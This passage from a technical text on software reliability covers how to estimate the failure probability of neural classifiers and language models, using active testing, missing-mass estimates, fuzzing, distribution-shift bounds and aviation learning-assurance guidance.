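Density estimates also get worse quickly as dimensions are added. In standard theory, halving the typical error takes about eight times as much data in two dimensions, 64 times as much in eight and 1,024 times as much in 16. Dividing each of the 16 dimensions of the compressed photographs into four intervals would give 4.3 billion cells for 60,000 images. Compression helps only if the numbers it keeps include whatever makes the classifier fail. In the underwater study, compression blurred the backgrounds, which matters only if some backgrounds confuse the classifier.

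The later version for images seems to count the operational profile twice. Common images already appear often in a dataset that represents use, so a random draw from it picks them often, and the density weights then favour them again. Suppose 90% of images are of a common type with a 1% failure probability, and 10% are of a rare type with 20%. The pfd is 0.029, and a plain average over random draws from the dataset would give this value. If both types fill equal volumes of the compressed space, weighting by density gives

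(0.9 × 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.2)/(0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1) = 0.012.

Weighting the examples is appropriate when the dataset does not represent the inputs the classifier will receive in use. Each example's weight should then be the probability density of its input in use divided by the density in the dataset.

Cell size depends on how many points are drawn. The dense points gave a minimum distance half that of the sparse ones, and so four times as many cells, only because there were more of them and some happened to lie closer together. A single wrong label can also spoil the estimate, because a mislabelled point in a dense region has close neighbours with a different label, and the method would use that tiny distance as the minimum for the whole problem.

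Zhao and colleagues acknowledge most of these difficulties, including the high-dimensional profile, the missing labels and the independence assumption. They doubt that any other method with weaker assumptions is as rigorous. However, if the task is only to find how often a classifier fails, sampling images from use and checking its answers requires much weaker assumptions.

### Labelling a sample from use

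With simple random sampling, testers draw n images from the operational dataset, have people label them and estimate the pfd as the number of failures divided by n. The standard error is √(pfd × (1 − pfd)/n). The digit classifier fails on 95 of 10,000 images, so its pfd is 0.0095. A sample of 200 contains 1.9 failures on average, and the standard error is 0.0069, nearly three quarters of the pfd. A sample of 50 contains no failures 62% of the time. In 18 of 30 repetitions with few labels, Guerriero and colleagues estimated this classifier's accuracy at 100%. Reducing the standard error to a tenth of the pfd would take more than 10,000 labels.

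Nearly all of that work goes into confirming correct answers, and *Iterative Assessment and Improvement of DNN Operational Accuracy* (2023) also stresses this waste. Testers can often guess where the failures are, because most classifiers report a confidence with each answer and the network's internal activity shows how far an image is from anything in the training data. It makes sense to label more of the doubtful images, provided the calculation corrects for their overrepresentation.

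The correction comes from survey statistics, where *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (2026) traces it to papers from 1943 and 1952. Suppose a draw picks image i with probability πᵢ from a pool of N. If the classifier mislabels that image, the testers count it as 1/(N × πᵢ) failures instead of one. An image with twice the average chance of selection counts half. On average, a draw then contributes

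Σ πᵢ × 1/(N × πᵢ) = (number of mislabelled images)/N,

where the sum runs over the mislabelled images. This is exactly the pfd, whatever the selection probabilities, as long as none of them is zero for a mislabelled image.

Suppose that 80 of the digit classifier's 95 failures are among the 1,000 images with the lowest confidence, and the other 15 are among the remaining 9,000. The testers have 200 labels to spend:

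| How they spend the labels | Failures they can expect to find | Standard error of the pfd |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 1.9 | 0.0069 |
| 100 on doubtful images, 100 on confident ones | 8.2 | 0.0046 |
| 190 on doubtful images, 10 on confident ones | 15.2 | 0.0118 |

The even split gives an estimate as precise as one from about 450 random labels. The lopsided split finds the most failures but gives the worst estimate, because each confident image stands for 900 others. If the classifier mislabels one of the ten confident images, the estimate rises by 0.09, more than nine times the true pfd.

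### How many labels the schemes save

Guerriero and colleagues designed DeepEST to give a good estimate while also finding many failures to learn from. It picks the first image at random. For each later image, with probability 0.8 it uses a weighted random draw that favours suspicious images and depends on what it has already sampled. Otherwise, it picks among the images with equal chances. If DeepEST has already found F failures and the next image had probability q of being selected, the estimate of the pfd at that step is (F + 1/q)/N if the classifier mislabels the image and F/N otherwise. The final estimate is the average over all steps.

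The experiments tested the method on five classifiers, with 200 labels and 30 repetitions. The table shows results for the variant that uses only confidence and the one that combines confidence with distance from the training data. The last column gives the number of randomly sampled labels needed to match the combined variant's precision.

| Classifier (accuracy) | Failures found: random | Confidence | Combined | Random labels that 200 combined ones replace |
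|---|---|---|---|---|
| CN5, digits (99.05%) | 1.9 | 44.6 | 11.9 | 1,570 |
| LeNet5, digits (98.68%) | 2.8 | 65.1 | 24.1 | 3,360 |
| CN12, photographs (80.66%) | 37.9 | 106.1 | 70.8 | 560 |
| VGG16, photographs (93.59%) | 12.6 | 85.0 | 24.9 | 100 |
| VGG16, 100 classes (70.48%) | 57.3 | 131.2 | 108.7 | 140 |

For both digit classifiers, the savings are large, at factors of 8 and 17. The combined variant did worse than random sampling on both VGG16 networks, though with 30 repetitions a twofold difference in either direction could be due to chance. The variant based on confidence alone found the most failures on all five classifiers but estimated the pfd less precisely than random sampling on each, like the lopsided split above. Guerriero and colleagues claim to find 5 to 30 times as many failures as existing methods, but their figures for the confidence variant range from 2.3 to 23.5 times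 as many as random sampling.

*DeepSample* (Guerriero, Pietrantuono and Russo, 2024), a later and much larger comparison by the same researchers, ran eight schemes on nine image classifiers and two networks that predict steering angles, with 50 to 800 labels, for a total of 33,000 runs. This time DeepEST's estimates were significantly worse than those of most other schemes. The two studies may not conflict, because the larger one ran DeepEST with one signal at a time, and the single-signal variants had mostly done worse than random sampling in 2021 as well.

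Stratified sampling did best, ranking among the top three schemes for precision in 22 of 24 comparisons. It sorts the images into ten groups by a signal such as confidence and labels a random sample from each, taking more from groups that are large or in which the signal varies a lot. It then combines the groups' failure rates in proportion to their size. Simple random sampling ranked in the top three in 12 comparisons, and its estimates improved most steadily with more labels. One of the new schemes, which picks whole groups with unequal probability, produced wild estimates whenever the classifier was confident and wrong.

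A tester who mainly needs a failure-rate estimate for a release decision should therefore probably stratify, or sample at random if no signal has been shown to predict this classifier's failures. DeepEST and similar methods suit a team that will retrain anyway and wants failures to study. Images used for retraining can't test the new version, because it was trained on their labels. The team can reuse its other labeled images, but if it picks a version for doing well on them, the failure rate they give for that version will be too low.

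### Using a second model's guesses

Recent work adds predictions from another model, which may be large and slow but is cheap compared with a person. Treating its guesses as true labels would bias the estimate. Ashouritaklimi, Kilian and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Active Testing*, use them only to correct for luck in the sample. Suppose a second model disagrees with the classifier on 2% of all images in the pool. In a random sample of 200, it happens to disagree on 3%, and the human labels show that the classifier is wrong on 2%. The sample evidently contains too many difficult images, so the testers lower their estimate:

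0.02 − λ × (0.03 − 0.02) = 0.01 with λ = 1.

The correction is zero on average, so it adds no bias for any fixed λ. With the best λ, it multiplies the variance by 1 − ρ², where ρ is the correlation between the uncorrected estimate and the correction. If ρ is 0.8, 72 labels with the correction give the same variance as 200 without it. If the second model makes the same mistakes as the classifier, ρ will be low and the tester gains little. Too large a λ increases the variance. When the uncorrected estimate and the correction have about the same variance, λ = 1 reduces the variance of the corrected estimate only if ρ is above 0.5, while λ = 0.5 reduces it if ρ is above 0.25.

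Ashouritaklimi and colleagues combine this with unequal sampling, and they never label an image twice. If the testers label M images in all, and the mth had a chance Q of selection among those that remained, its weight is

1 + (N − M)/(N − m) × (1/((N − m + 1) × Q) − 1).

This is 1 if all remaining images were equally likely, and almost exactly 1/(N × Q) for a small sample from a large pool, as before. In their tests on numerical tables and images, the method estimated errors better than earlier methods and needed substantially fewer labels for its confidence intervals to contain the true error as often as they should.

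The weights guarantee only that the estimate is right on average. *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models* (2025), which applies the approach to models that generate text, explains that it can improve on random sampling only through a good choice of what to label. Some methods lack the guarantee. For example, AcTracer, which picks images partly by the network's internal activity, gives an estimate that is not unbiased in theory, according to *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation*.

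An average error also may not show how a scheme behaves in a single test, and a tester usually runs only one. With the even split above, there is a 15% chance that the sample includes a confident failure, which adds 0.009 to the estimate and nearly doubles it. *Fault-Tolerant Evaluation for Sample-Efficient Model Performance Estimators* (2026) proposes that users state how large an error they can tolerate and judge estimators by that. This is more useful for a release decision than the mean squared error, which most of the studies report.

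### When the labels are wrong

All these calculations take the human label as the truth. Suppose the labeller is wrong with probability e, independently of the classifier, and there are only two labels. The classifier and the labeller then disagree with probability

pfd × (1 − e) + (1 − pfd) × e.

If the pfd is 0.001 and the labeller's error rate e is 0.01, the observed failure rate is about 0.011, so the testers would report an MTTF of 91 images for a classifier whose true MTTF is 1,000. Passing a failure-free test of 2,302 images becomes practically impossible, since even a perfect classifier would have about one chance in ten billion of agreeing with the labeller on every image.

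If the testers know e, they can solve the equation for the pfd:

pfd = (rate of disagreement − e)/(1 − 2e).

But they would have to know e precisely. With a disagreement rate of 0.011, an e of 0.008 gives a pfd of 0.003, while an e of 0.012 gives a negative pfd. More images would not help, because the uncertainty is in e.

Unequal sampling makes individual label errors more harmful. In the lopsided sample, one wrong label on an image classified with high confidence adds 0.09 to the estimate, the same amount as a real failure.

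Mistakes that the classifier shares with the labellers have the opposite effect and make the measured failure rate too low. The people who label the test images often follow the same instructions as those who labelled the training images, so the classifier can learn to make the same mistakes they do. If it has a pfd of 0.006 and the labeller makes the same mistake in five of every six failures, the testers will see a failure rate of only 0.001. Checking the payroll program against an older version with the same fault hides failures in the same way.

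Checking the disagreements a second time takes little work. With a pfd of 0.001 and e of 0.01, about 110 of 10,000 images will show a disagreement, and a careful expert can sort the ten or so real failures from the label errors. The expert must also check a random sample of the images on which the classifier and labeller agreed. If a sample of about 3,000 contains no shared mistakes, the expert can be 95% confident that such mistakes affect fewer than one in 1,000 of the images on which the two agreed.

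If people mislabel 1% of images and their errors are independent, taking the majority label of three people reduces the error rate to 0.03%. The reduction will be smaller in practice because difficult images tend to mislead all three, much as difficult inputs cause programs written by separate teams to fail together. Demonstrating a pfd of 0.0001 requires 30,000 images without a failure. At ten seconds per image, one person could label them in about two working weeks, but the final labels would have to be wrong on far fewer than one image in 10,000.

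## Inputs that no test drew

A labelled sample from the operational dataset shows how often a classifier fails on the mix of inputs in that dataset. Testing can still miss some inputs, because even a sample from the right distribution may lack rare kinds of input, and the distribution may change once the classifier is in use. Engineers can estimate the share of rare, unsampled kinds from the sample itself, but estimating the share of new inputs after a change in distribution requires an assumption about what changed.

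An example is a network that finds the runway in a camera image as an aircraft comes in to land. Its engineers have 10,000 landings drawn at random from an airline's records and count each runway as one kind of input.

### Counting the runways that appeared once

Some of the airline's future landings will be at runways the sample does not contain. Statisticians call the share of landings at those runways the *missing mass*. I. J. Good published the usual estimate of it in 1953, building on work by Alan Turing.

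The reasoning needs only one extra landing. Suppose the engineers draw a 10,001st. It is at a new runway exactly when its runway appears only once among all 10,001 landings. Because the order of the draws is random, any of the 10,001 could equally well have come last. The chance that the last landing is at a new runway is therefore the expected number of runways seen exactly once, divided by 10,001. The engineers have only the first 10,000 landings, so they use the count from those:

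missing mass ≈ f₁/n,

where f₁ is the number of kinds seen exactly once and n is the sample size. If 120 runways appear once, about 1.2% of future landings will be at runways missing from the sample.

The estimate is very close on average. Lee and Böhme (2024), in *How Much is Unseen Depends Chiefly on Information About the Seen*, cite a limit of 2/(n + 1) on its bias, which is 0.02 percentage points here. Chance adds a larger error, with a standard error of roughly √(f₁ + 2f₂)/n, where f₂ is the number of kinds seen exactly twice. If 50 runways appear twice, the standard error is 0.15 percentage points, so the missing mass probably lies between 0.9% and 1.5%. Lee and Böhme also used a search algorithm to look for better formulas. With at least as many samples as kinds, the formulas it found beat the Good-Turing estimate in over 96% of runs. Their mean squared error was roughly 80% of Good-Turing's,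 which makes the typical error about a tenth smaller.

Guarantees that hold for every possible distribution are much looser. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) uses one for the missing mass itself, which exceeds its average by more than ε with probability at most exp(−ε²n). For 10,000 landings and 95% confidence, ε is 1.7 percentage points, which is larger than the whole estimate.

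The estimate is also unreliable when very few kinds are rare. Suppose an airline uses its second runway for one landing in 10,000 and its first runway for all the others. In 37% of samples of 10,000 landings, the second runway never appears, so the estimate is zero while the true missing mass is 0.0001. In another 37% it appears once, so the estimate is 0.0001 while the true missing mass is zero. These errors cancel on average across samples, but not within a single sample. According to *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts* (2014), no estimator can keep the relative error in the missing mass small for every distribution, however large the sample.

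### From missing mass to a failure probability

Suppose the network passed all 10,000 test landings. Without assumptions about how it generalises from one runway to another, we can't rule out that it would fail at every runway that wasn't in the tests. Its probability of failure per landing could then be near 1.2%, which is an MTTF of about 83 landings.

This worst case is realistic if the engineers trained the network on those same landings or kept correcting it until it passed them all. A program that only stored the right answer for each runway in the sample would also have a perfect record, but it would fail at every new runway.

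If the engineers froze the network before drawing the sample, they can make a much stronger claim. The formula for failure-free testing puts an upper limit of 3/10,000, or 0.0003, on the probability of failure per landing at 95% confidence, and this limit includes landings on runways that the sample missed. A network that failed on a fixed 1.2% of landings would have had practically no chance of passing 10,000 random ones. The runways missing from the sample make up about 1.2% of use, but they were missed by chance, so they are unlikely to be the same runways where the network fails.

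The missing mass still matters for the frozen network because the 0.0003 is an average over the airline's current traffic. If the airline moves its flights to runways that no test included, that average no longer applies.

### What counts as a kind

The missing mass depends on what counts as a kind of input, and each definition has its own correct value. The engineers counted runways, but they could have counted combinations of runway, weather and time of day. If 2,000 of those combinations appeared only once, the missing mass would be 20%. If the engineers had distinguished only day from night, it would be practically zero. If they had treated every distinct photograph as its own kind, all 10,000 would appear once and the missing mass would be 100%.

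A definition of a kind of input is useful if the network treats all inputs of that kind alike, so that success on one implies success on the rest. "Payslip" is too broad a kind for the faulty payroll program, which fails only on payslips with a mid-month change of tax code. A definition this broad makes untested inputs look tested. Testing looks worthless if the definition is too narrow, because each success then covers few other inputs. Engineers seldom know where the right boundaries lie for a neural network.

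*Concentration of the missing mass in metric spaces* (2022) extends the estimate to inputs that have no natural list of kinds. The engineers choose a distance r and count the images in the sample that have no other image within r. If 300 of 10,000 images have none, about 3% of future images will be farther than r from everything in the sample. This replaces the choice of kinds with a choice of r. If r were as small as the cells that Zhao and colleagues used, within which the correct label should not change, most photographs would probably have no other image within r.

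### Species of program behaviour

Software testers use the estimate mainly in *fuzzing*, where a program called a fuzzer generates millions of random inputs to try to make the software crash. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) compares this to ecologists sampling insects in a rainforest. Each path through the program's code corresponds to a species, and the number of paths seen only once indicates how much is still undiscovered.

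He ran the fuzzer AFL on libjpeg-turbo, a widely used library for reading images. It caused no crash, and these were the estimates:

| | After 12 hours | After 24 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs generated | 63.6 million | 124.8 million |
| Paths seen exactly once | 447 | 95 |
| Chance that the next input takes a new path | 7 × 10⁻⁶ | 8 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Expected wait for a new path | about 1.5 minutes | about 15 minutes |
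| Estimated share of paths found | 77.6% | 97.9% |

The estimate in the last row also uses f₂, the number of paths seen exactly twice. It adds about f₁²/(2f₂) undiscovered paths to those already found. After 12 hours, the estimated total was about 6,370 paths. After a week, the fuzzer had found 5,392 and the estimated total had fallen to 5,408, so the early estimate was nearly a fifth too high.

A crash that nobody has seen yet belongs to an undiscovered species, so *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) treats the chance of finding a new species as an upper limit on the chance that the next input exposes an error. This limit is valid but rather loose. If the inputs were independent, running 63.6 million of them without a crash would support a limit of about 5 × 10⁻⁸ at 95% confidence, roughly 150 times lower than the limit from new paths. The species estimate is more useful for deciding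 when to stop testing, since it shows whether the fuzzer is still reaching new behaviour.

AFL's inputs are not independent, because it builds new inputs from earlier ones that reached new paths. The chance of finding a particular error therefore rises as it runs. Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021), in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*, found that estimators designed for independent inputs substantially understate the risk in this situation. An engineer who relied on them might have to run a campaign orders of magnitude longer to bring the actual risk down to the estimated risk. Neither f₁/n nor 3/n is therefore a safe limit here. Even a correct limit would apply to the fuzzer's inputs and not to users' inputs, so it would not be a limit on the pfd under an operational profile.

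The choice of species can also make the estimate wrong. Many testers treat blocks of code as the species, and one run can execute thousands of them. Lee and Böhme (2025), in *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, give an example where the 100th run enters a long, rarely used part of a program. The number of blocks seen only once rises from 4 to 1,021, so f₁/n rises from 0.04 to 10.21, which cannot be a probability. They instead count the runs that contain at least one block seen only once. There are three, which gives an estimate of 0.03.

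They compared the two counts on eight real programs, using a version of a fuzzer that keeps its inputs independent. After 24 hours of testing the font library FreeType, 59 runs contained the 425 blocks that had appeared exactly once. When they generated as many inputs again, 58 of the new runs reached new code. Across all eight programs, counting runs gave a median error one fifth as large as counting blocks did. The estimates became unreliable when the counts were small. After six hours of testing the image library libpng, nine runs contained a block seen exactly once, but only one run in the next batch reached new code.

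### When use follows another distribution

So far, the inputs in use have come from the same distribution as the test inputs. Now suppose the airline adds routes, and 1% of its landings are at runways it has never used before. Engineers call such a difference between testing and use a *distribution shift*.

A simple limit holds for every shift that leaves the correct answers unchanged. The *total variation distance* D between two distributions is the largest difference in the probability they give to any set of inputs. The inputs on which the network fails are one such set. Their probability in use can therefore exceed their probability in testing by at most D:

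pfd in use ≤ pfd in testing + D.

With the new runways, D is 0.01. If the pfd in testing was 0.0001, the upper limit on the pfd in use is 0.0101. An MTTF of 10,000 landings in testing then guarantees an MTTF of only 99 landings in use. The pfd almost exactly reaches this limit if the network fails at every new runway. To guarantee that the pfd will at most double, the engineers would have to know that D is no more than 0.0001.

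The engineers can rarely know that D is small. One way to look for a shift is to train a second classifier to guess whether an image comes from testing or from use. With equal numbers of each, the best possible classifier is right in (1 + D)/2 of cases. For D = 0.01 that is 50.5%, and the engineers would need about 27,000 images to have a fair chance of distinguishing that from guessing at random. For D = 0.0001 they would need about 270 million. If the classifier can't tell the images apart, that doesn't prove D is small, because a better classifier might succeed.

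The limit can be very pessimistic, because a network that has learned what runways look like will probably detect most of the new ones. But that is an assumption about how the network generalises, and someone has to justify it.

### Weighting the old tests

If engineers know how the operational profile has changed, they can use *importance weighting*, in which they weight each old test by the frequency of its input in current use divided by its frequency in testing.

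Weighting test results to match expected use works badly for conditions that were rarely tested. Suppose five of the 10,000 test landings (0.05%) were at night, and the airline plans to make 5% of its landings at night. Each night landing in the test then gets a weight of 100. If the network fails at the same rate by day and by night, the weighted estimate is only about as precise as one from 1,700 unweighted landings. If the network fails more often at night, five landings are unlikely to reveal the difference.

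If the tests included no night landings, calculating their weight would require dividing by zero. A program that averages over the tests it has will not report this. It leaves out night landings, which are 5% of use, so the true probability of failure on demand (pfd) could be up to 0.05 higher than the estimate.

Weighting by input also assumes that the correct answer for each input has not changed. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) prove in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* that this sort of assumption is unavoidable. Even someone with perfect knowledge of the old inputs and their labels, and of the new inputs without labels, cannot determine an arbitrary classifier's accuracy on the new inputs without further assumptions that determine the new labels.

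Suppose a program diagnoses an illness whenever an X-ray shows a spot. In the test data, half the patients are ill, and the spot appears in 90% of ill patients and 30% of healthy ones. The program is wrong for 25% of X-rays with a spot and 12.5% of those without, or 20% overall. At a new hospital, only 36% of X-rays have a spot, compared with 60% in the test data.

Perhaps a patient with a spot is as likely to be ill as before (*covariate shift*). The error at the new hospital is then 0.36 × 25% + 0.64 × 12.5% = 17%. Or perhaps the illness looks the same as before but fewer patients have it, only 10% (*label shift*). The error is then 0.1 × 10% + 0.9 × 30% = 28%. The unlabelled X-rays are identical in both cases, so a method that correctly gives 17% under covariate shift also gives 17% under label shift, where it is badly wrong.

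*Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) considers a further complication, in which the population changes while data quality deteriorates. If a hospital's new thermometer reports Fahrenheit, importance weighting may treat the readings as coming from many patients with extreme fevers. The paper notes that most research on predicting performance has relied on strong assumptions about where a change comes from.

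### Predicting accuracy without labels

Despite the proof, some methods often predict accuracy on new data quite well. Most use the classifier's confidence. Garg and colleagues propose *Average Thresholded Confidence* (ATC). Suppose a classifier misclassifies 10% of the labelled images from the old distribution. The testers find the confidence level below which 10% of those images fall. If 25% of the new images fall below the same level, the testers predict a 25% error rate. The images below the level need not be the misclassified ones, since only the proportions have to match.

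The table shows the average gap between predicted and true accuracy, in percentage points, after the researchers had adjusted the classifiers' confidence using the old data. "Average confidence" uses the classifier's mean confidence as the predicted accuracy, and the weighting method reweights old results by confidence level. "New subgroups" means that the classifier must recognise a familiar category from members of a kind it never saw in training, such as new breeds of dog.

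| Change in the images | Average confidence | Importance weighting | ATC |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet photographs, collected again or drawn by artists | 6.0 | 6.5 | 0.8 |
| ImageNet photographs, artificially corrupted | 8.5 | 10.1 | 4.9 |
| Satellite images (FMoW) | 12.8 | 4.3 | 2.7 |
| New subgroups, 13 categories (Entity-13) | 21.6 | 22.0 | 6.6 |
| New subgroups, 17 categories (Living-17) | 26.1 | 27.0 | 11.4 |
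| New subgroups, 26 categories (Nonliving-26) | 29.9 | 31.5 | 18.3 |

ATC had the smallest error in every row, but its error was still large for new subgroups, which are the closest thing in the table to inputs that no test drew. Labelled examples of other shifts didn't solve this. When the researchers used them to tune a rival method, its average error on new subgroups in one dataset fell from 24.4 to 13.3 points, still worse than the 10.2 that ATC reached without tuning.

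Even the best result, an average error of 0.8 percentage points, is too coarse for a target as demanding as a pfd of 0.001, because the error is eight times the target. A team can use ATC to notice that a classifier's accuracy has dropped from 95% to 80%, but not to certify that its MTTF is still 1,000 images.

Averages over all classes can also hide problems in the rare ones. *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (2026) includes a test on only the two rarest classes of artificially altered heart scans. Unadjusted confidence was off by 15.1 points on average and ATC by 3.2, with a standard deviation of 2.4.

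A cautious assessor would prefer a limit to a best guess. Mishra and Liu (2025), in *ODD*, warn that methods with a low average error often overestimate accuracy under large shifts, when a mistake matters most. They improve an earlier method by Rosenfeld and Garg, which trains a *critic*, a second classifier that agrees with the first on old images and disagrees with it as much as possible on new ones. The critic stands in for the worst plausible truth. The resulting limit is

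error in use ≤ error in testing + (disagreement on new images − disagreement on old images) + a sampling term.

If the classifier mislabels 5% of old images, and the critic disagrees with it on 20% of new images and 2% of old ones, the first two parts add up to 5% + (20% − 2%) = 23%. With 10,000 old and 10,000 new images and 95% confidence, the sampling term adds 2.7 points, so the limit is 25.7%.

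The original critic tends to be too pessimistic because old and new images overlap, so it has to agree and disagree with the classifier on nearly the same images. Mishra and Liu train another classifier to estimate the probability that an image is new rather than old, and weight the critic's disagreement on each new image by that probability. They report tighter limits that still hold reliably.

Both versions assume that the true labels disagree with the classifier no more than the trained critic does. This is plausible for ordinary changes in photographs, because the critic is trained to disagree with the classifier and those changes are not chosen to cause disagreement. The assumption is hard to check for inputs that nobody foresaw. The sampling term is a separate obstacle, since reducing it to 0.001 would take about 7.5 million images of each sort.

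### Refusing unfamiliar inputs

Engineers can also add a detector that rejects unfamiliar inputs while the system is running, and promise a low failure rate only for the inputs it accepts. In the landing example, the pilot takes over whenever the detector rejects an image.

Let q be the pfd on familiar inputs, u the share of use that is unfamiliar, and m the detector's miss rate, the share of unfamiliar inputs that it accepts. In the worst case the network fails on every unfamiliar input that gets through, so

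chance of an accepted failure ≤ q + u × m.

With q = 0.0001 and u = 0.01, the miss rate decides almost everything:

| Miss rate | Limit on the pfd | MTTF in landings |
|---|---|---|
| 100% (no detector) | 0.0101 | 99 |
| 20% | 0.0021 | 476 |
| 5% | 0.0006 | 1,667 |
| 1% | 0.0002 | 5,000 |

These count all landings. To state the pfd per accepted landing, the engineers divide by the share that the detector accepts.

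A detector that misses few unfamiliar inputs usually also rejects many familiar ones. If it rejects 5% of familiar landings and misses 5% of unfamiliar ones, the pilot has to take over in 5.9% of landings, and 84% of those alarms are false. If the pilot fails in 1 of every 1,000 takeovers, the takeovers add about 0.00006 to the system's failure probability.

Measuring m is the difficult part. If the detector rejects all 300 unfamiliar images in a test, its miss rate is below 1% at 95% confidence, but only for images from the same source. The airline needs to know how often the detector misses a new runway. Testing it on photographs of motorways doesn't measure that, because a new runway looks much more like the runways in the training data than a motorway does.

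Many detectors rely on the classifier's confidence, as ATC does. ATC's results for new subgroups suggest that a detector tested on obviously foreign images may do much worse on unfamiliar members of familiar categories. If errors on unfamiliar breeds had nearly always come with low confidence, and correct answers with high confidence, the share of low-confidence images would have matched the error rate much better. This evidence is indirect, since ATC was not used to decide which individual images to reject.

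A detector can also help engineers notice a shift. In the example, it rejected 5% of landings while all the runways were familiar. If 1% of landings are on unfamiliar runways, the rate rises to 5.9%, and the engineers can see the rise after several thousand landings without labeling any of them. The rate will not rise if the detector fails to recognize the new runways as unfamiliar.

### What generalisation bounds add

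A different line of research tries to limit a network's error from its training record alone. The simplest *generalisation bound* assumes that training picks one network out of N possible ones. With probability 1 − δ,

true error ≤ training error + √(ln(N/δ)/(2n)).

For a network with a million weights of eight bits each, N is 2^(8,000,000). With 10,000 training images, the last term is about 17, although no error rate can exceed 1. Reducing it to 0.001 would take nearly three trillion images.

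Researchers have found much better measures of a network's complexity than its number of weights. Garg and colleagues, writing in 2022, cite 2017 work by Dziugaite and Roy with bounds that rule out some error rates even for networks with more weights than training examples, but they still describe such bounds as typically loose compared with the true error. These bounds also assume that the inputs in training and in use come from the same distribution. Older versions allow the distribution to shift, but Mishra and Liu call them often vacuous in practice because they have to hold for every classifier in a family, when the assessor cares about only one.

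For a certificate, a fresh test set is simpler and stronger. The network is then fixed before the test, so N is 1 and the last term is 0.012 for 10,000 images. If the network fails on none of them, the formula for failure-free testing lowers the limit to 0.0003. Generalisation bounds would be valuable where labels are too scarce for a separate test, but the simple version is far too loose to support a pfd of 0.001.

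### Guidance for aircraft and cars

European aviation rules deal with unfamiliar inputs mainly by making developers define where a learned component may operate. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) began its rulemaking in response to the EU's AI Act. The terms of reference, EASA's *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, base the work on Issue 02 of the agency's concept paper on machine learning. According to Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025), the agency published a first proposal, NPA 2025-07, in November 2025, covering systems that assist people and systems that work with them. A second proposal, planned for 2026, is to apply the general framework to individual fields of aviation.

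EASA uses the term *learning assurance* for the evidence that developers have built a learned component properly. The developers describe an *operational domain* for the system and an *operational design domain* for the learned component. For the runway network, the design domain might specify the distance to the runway, the angle of approach, the light and the visibility. An aircraft can check these conditions in flight and hand over to the pilot when one of them is out of range. This check has a low miss rate for the listed conditions, but it can't detect changes in conditions that nobody listed.

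A design domain gives the permitted conditions but not how often each occurs, so it cannot replace an operational profile in calculating a pfd. Testing inside the domain does not ensure coverage either. Dividing each of those four conditions into ten ranges gives 10,000 combinations, and a random sample of 10,000 landings will miss many of them. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) finds that EASA's framework gives only limited guidance on turning assumptions about operation into evidence about the learned component. In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, the pilots' association ECA argues that calling a system "AI" does not justify less control or understanding of it.

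ISO 21448, a 2022 standard for road vehicles, sorts driving scenarios by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous. Developers have to argue that the risk from unknown hazardous scenarios is acceptably low, by criteria they set themselves. ISO/PAS 8800, from December 2024, adds guidance specific to artificial intelligence in cars. The Good-Turing estimate suits the search for unknown scenarios. If a fleet has driven a million kilometres and met 50 types of scenario exactly once, it should meet a new type about every 20,000 kilometres, provided it keeps driving on the same mix of roads. The count of 50 does not show how many of the new types will be hazardous.

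## Predicting failures of language models and agents before release

Unlike developers of a runway camera, developers of a chatbot can't list the conditions in which it may operate, because people ask it about anything. Many people also use language models as *agents*, which carry out long tasks by running commands, editing files and calling other programs. There is no specification to check the results against, and the same request can succeed on one attempt and fail on the next.

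### One prompt, many answers

A demand on a chatbot can be a single reply or a whole conversation. In *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models*, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues (2025) count tasks, where a task is a series of related messages with one aim, sent in a fresh chat. OpenAI's researchers, whose forecasts come later in this section, count replies. If a conversation has five replies on average, an MTTF of 1,000 replies is about 200 conversations. For an agent, the natural demand is the whole task, even though it may take hundreds of commands, because a user who asked for a working program gains little from one that is nearly finished.

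Somebody also has to decide what counts as a failure. It might be a program that fails its test script, an answer that an expert would reject, or a reply that a second model, called a *grader*, marks as a lie. The failure rate depends on that definition and on how well the script, expert or grader applies it.

The randomness arises because the model calculates a probability for every possible next piece of text at each step, and the software usually draws one at random. Each prompt therefore has its own probability of failure. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, call this the *elicitation probability* and estimate it by sampling many answers to the prompt or by using the probabilities the model assigns to a particular answer. Every payslip in the payroll program had a failure probability of zero or one, whereas a chatbot prompt can have any value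 in between. The chatbot's pfd is the average of these probabilities over prompts drawn from the operational profile.

Two chatbots with the same pfd can fail in different ways. Suppose one always fails on 1% of prompts and never on the others, while another has a 1% chance of failing on any prompt. Both have an MTTF of 100 prompts. Repeating a failed request won't help with the first chatbot, but will almost certainly work with the second. Testers need many different prompts to estimate the first chatbot's pfd, because sending one prompt 100 times shows little beyond how the chatbot handles that prompt.

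The results of a small experiment by Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues look more like those of the first chatbot. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 47.1% of 257 short programming tasks at the first attempt. The share rose to 49.4% when one success in three attempts was enough. If every task had a 47.1% chance of being solved at each attempt, the share would have risen to 85%. Most of the failures were therefore repeatable, although a test script that wrongly rejects correct programs would produce the same pattern.

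### Combining results from different kinds of task

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues propose HIP-LLM, a model that adds the operational profile to this kind of testing. It divides tasks into domains, such as coding and reasoning, and each domain into subdomains. Test results in one subdomain also count as evidence about the others in the same domain, but not about other domains.

Suppose the assessor expects a success rate of μ in a domain and holds that belief as firmly as if it came from ν earlier tests. After C successes in N tests of one subdomain, the expected success rate there is

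(C + μν)/(N + ν).

With μ = 0.85 and ν = 50, six successes in ten tests give an estimate of 0.81, while 600 in 1,000 give 0.61. The estimate for a subdomain with few tests therefore depends mostly on results from the rest of its domain, and more tests move it toward the subdomain's own success rate.

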